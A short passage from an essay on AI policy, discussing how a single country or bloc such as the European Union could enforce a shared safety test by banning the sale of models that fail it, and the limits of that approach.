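A country can also turn a shared test into a limit without American or Chinese consent by banning the sale of models that fail it. Aguirre wants every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Neither great power could veto such a law, though either could retaliate with tariffs or withhold its best models. A large market such as the European Union might be able to withstand this, and developers might then change their products everywhere to avoid making two versions. But the law would not apply to models that nobody tried to sell there.
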